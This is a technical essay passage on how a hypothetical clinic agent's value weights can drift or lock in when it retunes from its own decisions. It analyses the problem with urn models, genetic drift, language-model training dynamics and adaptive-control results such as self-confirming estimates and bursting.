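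The reason is easiest to see just above a fixed point. If the slope is 0.6, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the chance of siding with urgency by only 0.006, so f(w) is now below w and the weight tends to fall back. If the slope is 1.4, the chance rises by 0.014, so f(w) is above w and the weight tends to move further away. An agent exactly on such a point would stay there without noise, but there is always some noise. In Pemantle's sketch of the proof, random decisions eventually move the weight slightly off the point, and its tendency to move further away then has a fair chance of outweighing any noise that might bring it back.

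For the clinic agent, f(w) is the share of contested cases whose break-even weight is below w, so its slope at w measures how common cases with break-even weights near w are. If break-even weights are spread evenly, the slope is 1 everywhere and the agent is Pólya's urn. A fixed point repels the weight if cases that break even near it are more common than under an even spread, and attracts it if they are rarer. When they are more common, a slight rise in the weight flips enough of them to urgency to push the weight up again. Pólya's urn is thus a borderline case, and a modest change in the mix of patients is enough to remove its continuum of possible final weights.

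The slope also gives the speed. Near an attracting fixed point with slope m, the gap shrinks on average as n^(−(1 − m)).

| Slope at the fixed point | Increase in decisions needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.8 (Friedman's urn at 9:1) | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times |
| 0.95 | about a million times |

An attracting fixed point is therefore reassuring only if the slope there is well below 1. Random noise displaces the weight by an amount that shrinks as n^(−0.5). If the slope is below one half, an early lead shrinks faster than that, and later noise outweighs it. If the slope is above one half, the lead shrinks more slowly than the noise and continues to determine which side of the fixed point the weight is on. In Friedman's urn, the slope is above one half whenever a is more than three times b.

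The same comparison settles a case that Hill, Lane and Sudderth left open, in which f touches the line f(w) = w without crossing it. Suppose f(w) is above w on both sides of a fixed point p. A weight below p rises towards it, but a weight that gets past p keeps rising. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* showed that the weight can still settle at p if it approaches slowly enough, which requires f(w) − w to be less than half the remaining distance to p. The weight then stays too far below p for the dwindling noise to carry it across. An agent in this position looks settled, but a small upward push from outside would send it to another weight.

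### Following the majority of precedents

An agent can follow an urn model without storing a weight. Suppose the clinic agent decides hard cases by precedent, recalling one of its past decisions at random and copying it. It then sides with urgency with probability w, so its decisions again follow Pólya's urn.

Now suppose it recalls three past decisions and follows the majority. Urgency prevails if all three favoured it, which has probability w³, or if exactly two did, which has probability 3w²(1 − w). Together these give

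f(w) = 3w² − 2w³

An agent that follows the majority of three randomly drawn precedents sides with urgency 64.8% of the time when urgency's weight w is 0.6. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of this probability is 6w(1 − w), which is 0 at both ends and 1.5 at one half. The weight can't settle at one half because the slope there is greater than 1. Pemantle uses this example to show that the urn always ends at 0 or 1. Consulting three precedents therefore makes the agent eventually ignore one of its two values, although it sounds more careful than consulting one, which would let the weight settle anywhere.

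The slide is slow at first. Leaving chance aside, a weight of 0.51 after 1,000 decisions becomes 0.54 after 16,000, 0.77 after a million and 0.95 after ten million. Someone who inspected the agent after 16,000 decisions would probably see nothing wrong. (Training a language model on its own majority answers raises a related problem, which has its own section below.)

Some randomness in the decisions makes the final weight less extreme. If the agent settles a tenth of its cases by a fair coin toss and the rest by the majority of three precedents, the weight still moves away from one half, but it ends near 0.06 or 0.94. If coin tosses settle more than a third of the cases, the slope at one half drops below 1 and the weight converges to one half. This remedy leaves many decisions to chance and works slowly. With 40% coin tosses the slope is still 0.9, so halving the gap between the weight and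 one half takes about a thousand times as many decisions as the agent has already made.

### When one value wins every time

In Pólya's urn, both values keep winning cases forever, at whatever rate the process settles to. With stronger reinforcement, one value can stop winning altogether.

Let each value's chance of prevailing be proportional to g(n), where n is the number of balls it has. Pólya's urn has g(n) = n. An agent with g(n) = n² is easy to describe: it recalls two past decisions, follows them if they agree, and otherwise draws another two. At w = 0.6 it sides with urgency 69% of the time. Herman Rubin found the condition that separates these two agents. If the sum

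1/g(1) + 1/g(2) + 1/g(3) + …

is finite, then with probability 1 there comes a point after which the same value wins every case. If the sum is infinite, that never happens. The sum is infinite for n and finite for n², or for any power of n above 1.

Oliveira gives a short proof in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. Each value has its own alarm clock and wins a case whenever that clock rings. After a value's nth ball, the time until its next ring is random, with an average of 1/g(n). These random times are memoryless, so the chance that urgency's clock rings next is always g at urgency's current ball count divided by the sum of g for both values, as in the urn.

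If the sum is finite, the waiting times shrink so fast that a clock rings infinitely often within a finite time. For n², starting from one ball, this takes 1.64 units of time on average. One of the two clocks finishes its infinitely many rings first. By then the other has rung only finitely many times, so its value wins only that many cases in total.

*Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* distinguishes further outcomes for g(n) = n^p, including one in which a value keeps the lead permanently while other values still win some decisions.

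| Power p | Final weight | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | one half | the lead keeps changing hands |
| between 1/2 and 1 | one half | one value eventually leads for good, by a shrinking share |
| 1 (Pólya's urn) | random | one value eventually leads for good |
| above 1 | 0 or 1 | one value eventually wins every case |

The slope of the response function at one half is p, so the boundaries at 1/2 and 1 are the same as in the slope test. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extended Rubin's condition to urns in which g is itself random. In these urns too, the chance that one value eventually takes every case is either 0 or 1.

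Oliveira studied how long the takeover lasts, which Rubin's theorem leaves open. If a value has 52% of a large number of balls, then with very high probability its share will never again fall to 51%. But the first clear lead can take a long time to appear. The chance that the losing value still holds, for example, 40% of the balls after n decisions shrinks only as n^(1−p). For p = 2, ten times as many decisions make this chance ten times smaller, but for p = 1.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many. A weight that has stayed near one half for years is therefore weak evidence that the agent is stable.

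The wrong value can win even when there is a good reason to favour the other. Suppose the agent follows g(n) = n² but multiplies urgency's side by 1.5 for a sound reason. This moves the repelling fixed point from 0.5 down to 0.4, and the two ends still attract. If early chance takes urgency's weight well below 0.4, the agent will probably end up ignoring urgency despite this advantage.

### Three or more values

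The weights can cycle when there are three values, but not when there are two. With two values, the weight moves along a line, so to cycle it would have to pass back through weights where the average pull points the other way.

Plain proportional reinforcement behaves much as before. Pólya's urn with three colours settles at a random mixture, and if it starts with one ball of each, every mixture is equally likely. Problems arise when the values beat each other in a cycle. Suppose the agent also considers how much a patient would benefit from surgery, and it puts urgency before waiting time, waiting time before benefit, and benefit before urgency. Each ranking could seem reasonable to an agent that compares only two considerations at a time.

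Laslier and Laslier (2013) analysed such cycles in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, using a process that draws two alternatives from an urn at each step, compares them, and adds a ball for the winner. With three alternatives in a cycle, the shares never settle, with probability 1. When urgency has a large share, benefit wins most of its comparisons and its share grows. Waiting time, which beats benefit, grows next, followed by urgency, which beats waiting time, and the cycle repeats. In the smooth approximation, the product of the three shares stays constant, so they can't approach equality, where the product is greatest.

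The process can instead draw three alternatives at a time, compare two of them, compare the winner with the third, and add a ball for the final winner. The product of the shares then rises, and each share converges to one third. This is arguably the right result for a cycle, since no alternative deserves a larger share than the others. Comparing more options at once stabilizes this agent, whereas consulting more precedents drove the two-value agent to an extreme.

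The cycle also runs on logarithmic time. When the shares are nearly equal, the number of decisions grows about 53,000-fold over one full cycle, and a new value takes the lead each time the number grows about 38-fold. An agent that puts urgency first at its thousandth decision might not put another value first until its forty-thousandth. In between, its weights could easily look locked in.

With more values, the weights can follow more complicated paths. *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walks and a Conjecture of Pemantle* (Benaïm, 1997) proved that, under mild conditions, a broad class of reinforced processes behaves in the long run like a smooth deterministic flow. The slope test for a single weight must therefore be replaced by an analysis of the whole flow, which may contain loops as well as resting points.

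### Where the term "lock-in" comes from

The economist W. Brian Arthur brought the idea of lock-in into economics. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. Chance events, such as a dog running into the road, give one side an early lead, and eventually everyone drives on the same side. The economic history article *Path dependence* gives a similar example. Railways have a reason to copy one another's track gauge, because a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it.

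In Arthur's formal model, which isn't an urn, two kinds of buyers arrive in random order, one naturally preferring technology A and the other B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose the natural preference is worth ten units and each earlier adopter adds one. While the technologies are within ten adopters of each other, buyers follow their own tastes, and the lead wanders at random. Once B is more than ten ahead, even buyers who naturally prefer A do better with B, so A never gains another buyer. With these numbers, it takes an average of 121 buyers for one technology to get that far ahead.

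*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) appeared in the *Economic Journal* after four leading journals had turned it down over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page. Arthur also used urn models in related work during the 1980s, and Pemantle describes two of them. If new customers choose between two computer makers in proportion to existing sales, the market is Pólya's urn and the makers' shares settle at random values. If existing sales attract new customers more than proportionally, one maker takes the whole market.

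Arthur listed four features of such markets: the outcome may be inefficient, it resists small incentives to change, nobody can predict it from supply and demand, and small early events can decide it. A value weight can be locked in without the outcome being bad.

Other economists have mainly criticised the claim that lock-in can be inefficient. They argue that lock-in is a problem only if people are stuck with something worse than an alternative they know about and could afford to switch to. But then somebody could make money by organising the switch, for instance by subsidising the first customers of the better product, so harmful lock-in should be rare and short-lived.

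One possible reply is that no one owns the technologies in Arthur's 1983 model, so whoever paid for a switch could not recover the cost from later users. Each buyer chooses alone and does best by joining the majority. Arthur accepted that patented techniques don't fit the assumption that no one owns the technology, so the criticism is stronger where a company owns the better product than where the choice is between common standards, such as which side of the road to drive on.

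The clinic agent's weights resemble the unowned standards. Nobody stands to profit from moving w from 0.75 to 0.6, and the agent's updates give it no reason to do so, because they draw only on what prevailed in past decisions. Patients who wait too long as a result have reason to object, but their objections don't enter the decision history unless someone adds them.

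## When recent decisions count more: random drift to one value

Early draws affect an urn so strongly because the balls they add are never removed. A designer can avoid this by keeping the step size s fixed, so that the influence of old decisions fades. With s = 0.05, a decision loses nearly all its influence after 200 more decisions, so an unusual first week can't hold the weight in place for years. But if f(w) = w, a fixed step also guarantees that the weight on one of the two values eventually shrinks toward zero.

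### Why the weight ends at 0 or 1

The average change in the weight is s(f(w) − w). When f(w) = w, this change is zero, so the expected weight stays at its starting value.

The product w(1 − w) measures how much balance remains between the values. It is 0.25 when they count equally and 0 when one of them has all the weight. If urgency prevails, the product becomes (w + s(1 − w)) × (1 − s)(1 − w). If waiting time prevails, it becomes (1 − s)w × (1 − w + sw). Multiplying each result by its probability and adding the two gives

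w(1 − w)(1 − s) × [w + s(1 − w) + (1 − w) + sw] = w(1 − w)(1 − s)(1 + s)

Each decision therefore multiplies the expected balance by 1 − s², so the expected balance shrinks toward zero. Since the balance can't be negative, an average close to zero means nearly every copy of the agent has a weight close to 0 or 1. With s = 0.05 and a starting weight of 0.5, fewer than 2% of copies still have a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 after 2,000 decisions.

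A single copy also can't keep swinging between the extremes. The martingale convergence theorem implies that a bounded quantity whose average change is always zero must settle at some value. The weight can't settle between 0 and 1, because every decision there moves it up by s(1 − w) or down by sw. Near 1, a single decision for waiting time would lower the weight by almost s, so if the weight settles at 1, urgency must win every case after some point. With s = 0.05, an agent with a weight of 0.99 has an 82% chance of never siding with waiting time again.

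The chance that urgency takes over equals its starting weight, because the average weight across copies stays constant. If the weight starts at 0.6 and always ends at 0 or 1, then 60% of copies must end at 1 to keep the average at 0.6.

The step size determines how long this takes.

| Step size | Decisions until an old decision's influence halves | Decisions until the expected balance halves | Time for the balance to halve at ten contested cases a day |
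|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 69 | 1 week |
| 0.05 | 14 | 277 | 4 weeks |
| 0.01 | 69 | about 6,900 | 2 years |
| 0.001 | 693 | about 693,000 | 190 years |

Making the step ten times smaller makes the agent's memory ten times longer and the balance between the two values last a hundred times longer. A small enough step could therefore keep the agent using both values for as long as the system runs, but it would also make the agent slow to respond if the director wanted the weight to change.

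### How forgetting changes the outcome

The full-history agent follows the same equations with shrinking steps. Its steps are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, so its expected balance is multiplied by 1 − 1/9, then 1 − 1/16, then 1 − 1/25 and so on. These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never falls below 2/3. On average, the agent therefore loses at most a third of its starting balance, however many cases it decides. It settles at a random mixture of the two values.

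Pemantle's general rule is that the weight is certain to end at 0 or 1 if and only if the squares of the step sizes add up to infinity. Fixed steps meet this condition, and so do steps that shrink as 1/√n. An agent designed as a compromise between full memory and a fixed step may therefore still lose one of its values.

The next table shows how much of the variation in the final weights the early decisions account for, among copies that start at 0.5.

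| Decisions so far | Variation settled, full history | Variation settled, fixed step of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 2.5% |
| 98 | 98% | 22% |
| 998 | 99.8% | 92% |

Forgetting stops the first few cases from dominating the outcome, but chance still decides it, over hundreds of decisions instead of ten. The outcome is also more extreme. Of the full-history agents that start with one ball of each colour, 80% end with a weight between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with none of the fixed-step agents.

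An auditor could mistake the full-history agent for one with a fixed weight. In the fixed-step agent's log, one value eventually wins every case, which could look like a firm principle.

### The parallel with genetic drift

The same mathematics describes genetic drift in population genetics. In the standard model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, a population has a constant number M of copies of a gene, in two variants that are equally good for survival. Each generation draws its M copies at random from the previous one. A variant's expected share stays constant, but the expected product of the two shares is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, because each draw shifts the proportions slightly and the next draw starts from the shifted proportions. Eventually every copy is the same variant.

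When s² equals 1/M, one decision corresponds to one generation. An agent with a step size of 0.05 then loses balance as fast as a population with 400 copies of the gene, or 200 animals with two copies each. An agent with a step size of 0.01 has a longer memory and loses balance more slowly, at the rate of a population of 5,000 animals.

The parallel is even closer for an agent with limited storage. Suppose it keeps only 100 past verdicts, decides each contested case by copying one of them at random, and then overwrites a randomly chosen entry with the new verdict. Its expected balance halves about every 3,500 decisions. Once all 100 entries favour urgency, the agent has nothing else to copy, so it can't favour waiting time again without outside help.

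In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found genetic drift in the mathematics of training language models. In the method they analysed, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. Because the model writes only a limited number of answers, the sample differs by chance from the model's true probabilities. The resulting noise has the same form as in the Wright–Fisher model, and it vanishes as one type of answer approaches 0% or 100%.

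This training is neutral, like the clinic agent with f(w) = w, only if the checker's marks carry no information about which answers are correct. Rad and colleagues define J as the share of correct answers that the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. When J is zero, only random drift remains. When J is positive, correct answers take over, and when it is negative, wrong ones do. In experiments that trained a small Qwen model to write Python code, performance rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

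Even with a good checker, the correct approach that starts out most common crowds out the others in the same equations. If two correct approaches start with 60% and 40% of the probability, the average trend favours the first, whereas under pure drift the second would take over 40% of the time. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified case with several equally good options, two standard training algorithms eventually put all the probability on one option once chance has given it a lead. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, a kind of anchor, prevented this collapse in one of the algorithms. The good options then kept their original proportions, so the penalty couldn't restore variety the model had already lost.

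### Whether noise can free a trapped agent

Suppose chance has taken the clinic agent's weight on urgency, w, to nearly 1. Chance is then unlikely to bring it back, because the agent considers waiting time only in proportion to that value's weight, and so almost never considers it. The variance of the next change in w is s²w(1 − w), which is close to zero when w is close to 1.

A mix of patients that pulls the weight towards the middle doesn't fully prevent this drift. Every contested case has a break-even weight between 0 and 1, so an agent at either extreme decides all of them the same way. With a fixed step, a long enough run of luck will eventually carry the weight to an extreme for almost any mix of patients. This can take longer than the lifetime of any clinic if the pull towards the middle is strong and the step is small.

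To avoid drifting to one value, the agent needs noise whose size doesn't depend on the weight w. Suppose a fair coin settles a fraction e of contested cases, and the agent logs those verdicts like any others. The response function becomes (1 − e)w + e/2, which never reaches 0 or 1. With a fixed step s, the weight keeps changing indefinitely. For small steps, its long-run distribution is approximately Beta(e/s, e/s). Pólya's urn also has Beta-distributed limits.

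With s = 0.05 and coin tosses in 1% of cases, the agent's weight is below 0.1 or above 0.9 about two thirds of the time and crosses from one extreme to the other roughly every 4,000 decisions. With coin tosses in 10% of cases, the weight is at those extremes only about 6% of the time. All weights are equally likely when e, the share of cases decided by coin toss, equals s. When e is smaller than s, the agent appears locked into one value for long periods and then switches to the other by chance.

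These coin tosses can prevent permanent lock-in, but they don't make the weight any more likely to be right. They carry no information about which value should count for more, so they move the agent away from a good weight as easily as from a bad one.

#### Habit without any feedback

*By Force of Habit* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) models a person who keeps eating at the same restaurant because it has become familiar. All the restaurants are equally good, but each visit to one makes it more attractive, and this boost fades with time. At each step the person considers one alternative and is more likely to switch if it seems better, but may switch even if it seems worse.

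If the boosts fade fast enough to have a finite total, the person always leaves eventually. The typical wait grows exponentially with that total multiplied by how strongly the person responds to differences in attractiveness. The wait is about 22,000 steps when the product is 10 and nearly 500 million when it is 20. If the boosts fade slowly enough, the total grows without limit and the person may never leave. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) compares this model's dependence on history with that of Pólya's urn.

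Forgetting has the opposite effect in the clinic results, where it leads to permanent capture while full memory preserves a mixture, because memory controls different things in the two models. Moran and colleagues add up the boosts, so a longer memory can widen the gap between a familiar restaurant and the rest indefinitely. The clinic agent uses shares, which can't exceed 1. With fading memory, the restaurant-goer also always has some minimum chance of switching, whereas the clinic agent's chance of siding with the losing value falls to zero along with that value's weight. Forgetting therefore allows an escape only if the agent retains some chance of choosing differently.

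#### Noise combined with feedback

Noise can have a larger effect when one option is better and the agent experiences the results. Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options and remembers only the best payoff from each. It usually picks the option with the higher remembered payoff, and a noise setting determines how often it deviates. In their main example, the payoffs are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 0.5 for the worse option and 1 for the better one.

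With almost no noise, each agent sticks with whichever option it happened to try first, so half end up with the worse one and the average payoff is about 0.75. As the noise setting rises towards 0.5, more agents escape the worse option. At 0.5 and above, all agents in a simplified version of the model eventually favour the better option, and simulations of the full model show much the same pattern.

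Too much noise delays the benefit. In the simplified model, with the noise setting at 1.5, halving the remaining gap to the best average payoff takes about four times as many decisions. At a setting of 3, it takes 32 times as many. With infinite noise, memory has no effect and the average returns to 0.75. In the simulations, the best noise level moved towards zero over time when payoffs had an upper limit, but kept rising when very large payoffs were relatively common. Mitsokapas and Harris point out that an agent that doesn't know the payoff distributions can't work out the best setting for itself, though an outside organisation might be able to adjust the noise.

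In this model, noise only makes the agent try the neglected option. The payoff, which the agent doesn't control, makes that escape an improvement, but the clinic agent's log contains no payoffs.

Even with feedback, an agent can settle on the wrong action if it commits too quickly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule called linear reward-inaction, which makes the same fixed-step update as the clinic agent but only after a success. An agent using this rule always settles on a single action, sometimes the wrong one, though less often with a smaller step. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, a small-step approximation gives an agent that starts evenly balanced about a 14% chance of settling on the worse action at a step size of 0.1, and about 3% at 0.05. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) found a similar problem in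 some faster learning rules: the agent can choose a worse action so many times in a row that it never tries the others again.

Adding a little noise to such rules doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) examined agents that play games together and learn from the payoffs, with small random disturbances to their choices. In the long run, each agent still concentrates on a single action, and the analysis couldn't rule out combinations of actions where some agent would do better by switching.

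The clinic agent would also need a standard for what counts as a success. If it scored outcomes with its current weights, then at w = 1 it would judge every decision by urgency alone. Each attempt to follow the other value would look like a mistake, and the feedback would strengthen the weight it was supposed to test.

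## When outcomes are measured too: results from adaptive control

Since the 1950s, engineers have built adaptive controllers, machines that retune themselves based on measured results. An adaptive controller steers a system whose properties are partly unknown. It estimates those properties from data, acts on the estimates, and uses the results to update them. Like the clinic agent, it produces much of its own data. But it also measures how far the result was from a target that its own settings don't determine.

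### The MIT rule

Suppose a second program at the clinic keeps the surgical waiting list near the director's target length by changing how many referrals the clinic accepts each week. A setting, θ, determines how strongly the program responds when the list is off target. The tracking error, e, is the list's actual length minus the target.

Whitaker and colleagues devised an early method for adjusting such a setting in 1958, when engineers wanted autopilots that could cope with a wide range of flight conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give the method, known as the MIT rule, as

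rate of change of θ = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

Here k sets the speed of adjustment, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change if θ rose slightly. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces e² and stops when the error is zero.

The clinic agent's update, s(c − w), has a similar form, with c − w in place of the tracking error. But c is the agent's own decision, so c − w can't show that w is wrong the way the tracking error can for θ.

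Engineers soon found that the MIT rule can become unstable, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting is long enough. Suppose a setting is 1 unit too high, and each week the controller subtracts half of the reported error. With up-to-date reports, the error shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If the reports are three weeks old, the controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed. The setting overshoots to 1.25 units too low, swings back to 1.5 units too high, and the swings keep growing.

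To prevent this, engineers designed update rules around a quantity that can never grow. In a simple case, the quantity is

V = (tracking error)² + (error in the estimates)²

with suitable scaling. The rule makes V fall at a rate proportional to the square of the tracking error. V therefore stops falling once the tracking error reaches zero, even if the estimates are still wrong.

The standard stability theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimates become correct either. As stated in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021), it guarantees that both kinds of error stay bounded from any starting point, and that the tracking error goes to zero if the measured signals stay bounded. For an aircraft this is mostly good news, because the autopilot can fly safely before it has learned everything about the plane. It is less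 reassuring if people want to treat the estimates as facts or use them in new conditions.

### Persistent excitation

Correct estimates require data that vary enough to tell the unknown quantities apart. Let φ(t) be the list of measured signals that multiply the unknowns. The signals are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T

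where I is the identity matrix. In words, every combination of the unknowns must affect the data by at least some minimum amount in every window of length T. An informative first month isn't enough, because the condition has to keep holding.

*Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example that fails the condition. The two signals are sin t and −sin t, so they always move by equal amounts in opposite directions. The data then determine the difference between the two unknowns but not their sum.

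The clinic could easily end up in this position. Suppose it has ten operating slots a day and records only how much patients' total health gain changes when it shifts slots between the two groups. Each slot it adds for urgent patients is one fewer for people who have waited longer, so however often it changes the split, it can learn only how much more one group gains per slot than the other. It can then decide which way to move a slot, but not whether an eleventh slot would be worth its cost.

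### When wrong estimates do no harm

A controller can also remove variety from its own data. Let y be the number of patients on the list above the target, and let u be the change in accepted referrals. Next week's excess is

next y = ay + bu + noise

Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 1, so any excess stays on the list and each extra referral adds one patient. The controller uses the rule u = −Ky. With K = 0.3, it accepts three fewer referrals when the list is ten patients too long. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

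next y = (a − bK)y + noise

The data therefore reveal only a − bK, which is 0.7. Several different estimates fit equally well.

| Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Predicted share of the excess left after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.70 |

More data won't help, because u is always −0.3 times y, so the two signals never vary separately. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) makes the same point for systems with many variables. Under a fixed linear rule of this kind, an observer can at best estimate the combined behaviour of the system and its controller.

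Whether this matters depends on which quantities the controller needs. If changing referrals carries no penalty, the best rule removes the whole excess at once, which requires K = a/b. A controller that estimates a = 0.8 and b = 1 will use K = 0.8 and predict an average excess of zero. A fifth of the excess actually remains, so the data contradict the estimates and the controller has to revise them. Once the estimated ratio is right, the prediction is right. Estimates of a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 are both half the true values, but they still give the best rule, K = 1.

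Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, call an error "invisible" if data collected under the best rule can't reveal it, and "harmless" if it doesn't make the controller perform worse. When control actions carry no penalty, the invisible errors in this example are all harmless. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1985 paper by Becker, Kumar and Wei for a similar result, that the settings of a controller tracking a target can converge to false values while its output still approaches the target.

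### False estimates that confirm themselves

Now suppose that changing referrals has a downside, because the clinic has to turn patients away. The controller is meant to minimise the long-run average of y² + u². With the true values a = 1 and b = 1, the best K is about 0.62.

Suppose the controller's estimates are instead a = 0.76 and b = 0.2. By these estimates, about a quarter of any excess clears by itself and cutting referrals has little effect, so large cuts don't seem worthwhile and the best K works out to 0.3. With K = 0.3, the estimates predict that 70% of the excess will remain each week, and 70% does remain. Every week's data therefore agree with the false estimates, and for as long as the controller keeps them, its cost is 32% higher than necessary.

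In general, estimates â and b̂ confirm themselves if the rule they lead to, K̂, satisfies

â − b̂K̂ = a − bK̂

In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) proved a version of this for systems that move randomly between states. Their controller has a finite list of possible models and always acts on the one that best fits the data so far. If the true model is on the list, the estimate converges to a model that correctly predicts how the system behaves under the control rule based on it, though this may not be the true model.

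Kumar extended the problem in 1983 to linear systems with quadratic costs, like the waiting-list example. He showed that the estimates can converge to a false model with positive probability, and that the resulting costs can be permanently higher than necessary, as reported in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998).

Campi and Kumar also explain why false estimates that confirm themselves can overstate the lowest achievable cost but never understate it. The real system and the estimated one behave identically under K̂, so they have the same cost under that rule. K̂ is the best possible rule for the estimated system, but there may be a better one for the real system. The real system's lowest possible cost is therefore no higher than the estimated system's. In the example, the false model puts the minimum at 2.14, while the real minimum is 1.62.

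Their remedy uses this asymmetry. The estimator scores models on how well they fit the data, plus a small bonus for a low achievable cost. If an optimistic model is false, acting on it produces results that contradict it. The bonus has to grow without limit, because otherwise it would eventually stop mattering. It also has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of time, so that it doesn't overwhelm the data.

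The more common remedy is to experiment. In 1960, the control theorist Feldbaum argued that a controller's actions must both probe the system to learn about it and keep it under control, and that too much of either interferes with the other. Since experiments can make control worse, the methods in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) add random exploration that fades to zero.

The amount of exploration needed depends on whether the invisible errors are harmless. Vignola and colleagues proved that if they are, a short period of exploration at the start is enough, and the expected extra cost grows no faster than the squared logarithm of the number of steps. They also described a family of systems, including one with harmful invisible errors, for which any method's worst-case extra cost grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. Between 10,000 and a million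 steps, the squared logarithm grows 2.25-fold and the square root tenfold.

The same thing could happen to value weights that an agent adjusts using measured outcomes. If the clinic agent underestimates how much long-waiting patients gain from treatment, it may treat them in ways that keep the estimate looking right. The outcomes can rule out only weights whose predictions fail under the policy those weights produce. Some weights would still fail this test. The basic clinic agent has no such test, because it predicts only its own decisions.

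### Drift and bursting

A controller can perform well for a long time while its settings move towards values that will make it fail. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain this with an example that Brian Anderson published in 1985. In a waiting-list version of it, the target is 100 patients and the controller uses two settings:

change in referrals = θ₂ × 100 − θ₁ × (list length)

With a = 1 and b = 1, the correct value of both settings is 1. But if the settings are equal, the controller makes no change when the list is exactly on target, so quiet weeks are consistent with any equal pair. The value of the pair matters only when something disturbs the list, because the deviation from the target is then multiplied by 1 − θ₁ each week.

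| Both settings | A deviation of +10 patients over the next three weeks |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | −5, +2.5, −1.25 |
| 1.9 | −9, +8.1, −7.3 |
| 2.1 | −11, +12.1, −13.3 |

The failure starts with a long period in which the list stays near 100, so the data contain almost no information about the size of the two settings. Small disturbances, such as counting errors, can then make both settings rise slowly together. Performance hardly changes at first, so someone watching only the list would see no reason to intervene.

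When the settings are close to 2, a new disturbance dies out slowly. Above 2, each correction is larger than the deviation it was meant to remove, and the list swings more and more widely between too long and too short. Engineers call this a burst. The swings give the controller varied data, so it can correct its settings and bring the list back to 100. But the new settings may also be wrong, and the drift can start again once the list is steady.

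Better measurements don't necessarily make the worst burst smaller. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved this for a broad class of estimators by constructing the failure. Suppose an input's true effect is 1 per unit. The estimator first receives only inputs of about 0.001, so a disturbance of at most 0.004 can make the effect look like 5 per unit, and the estimate converges to 5. When an input of 10 then arrives, the estimator predicts 50 but the result is 10, an error of 40. Cutting the disturbance to a tenth leaves this error unchanged if the early inputs are also ten times smaller.

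The true values can also drift. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to changes that don't affect the current data, so it detects them only when the inputs change.

An agent that adjusts its value weights using outcomes could burst in much the same way. Suppose that for several months all the clinic's contested cases are lopsided, with break-even weights below 0.2 or above 0.8. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 then leads to the same decisions and outcomes. Noise in the outcome measure could move the weight from 0.5 to nearly 0.8 without changing any patient's treatment. When finely balanced cases return, the agent suddenly decides most of them for urgency.

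If the agent measures harm to long-waiting patients, those measurements can lead it to lower its weight on urgency again. An agent that retunes only from its own decisions can't correct the weight this way. Its log would show a series of decisions that favored urgency, and the retuning rule would respond by raising the weight further.

### Rohrs's counterexample

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) argued that the existing methods of adaptive control were unfit for practical use. They objected that the stability proofs assumed designers knew the order of the system, which is roughly how many internal variables its behaviour depends on. But real machines always have some fast vibrations or small delays that the model leaves out, and outside disturbances always affect them.

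The researchers simulated a simple system with three internal variables, but the controller treated it as having only one. The other two mattered only for fast movements. The researchers then introduced disturbances of a few millionths of a unit. In most of these runs, the target was a constant 0.3.

| Target | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00000559 × sin 16.1t | growing oscillation, then instability |
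| 0.3 | 0.000008 × sin 5t | output seems to settle, a setting drifts, then instability |
| 0 | constant 0.000003 | output stays settled for a long time, a setting drifts, then instability |

In the last run, the controller only had to hold the output at zero against a tiny constant disturbance, and it still failed.

The drift occurs because the update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and keeps a running total of the products. Suppose the error is A sin ωt and the signal contains C sin ωt. Their product is AC sin² ωt, which averages AC/2, so the total grows by about ACt/2 over a time t. If the controller can't remove this error, the setting keeps moving in one direction indefinitely, even if the error never grows.

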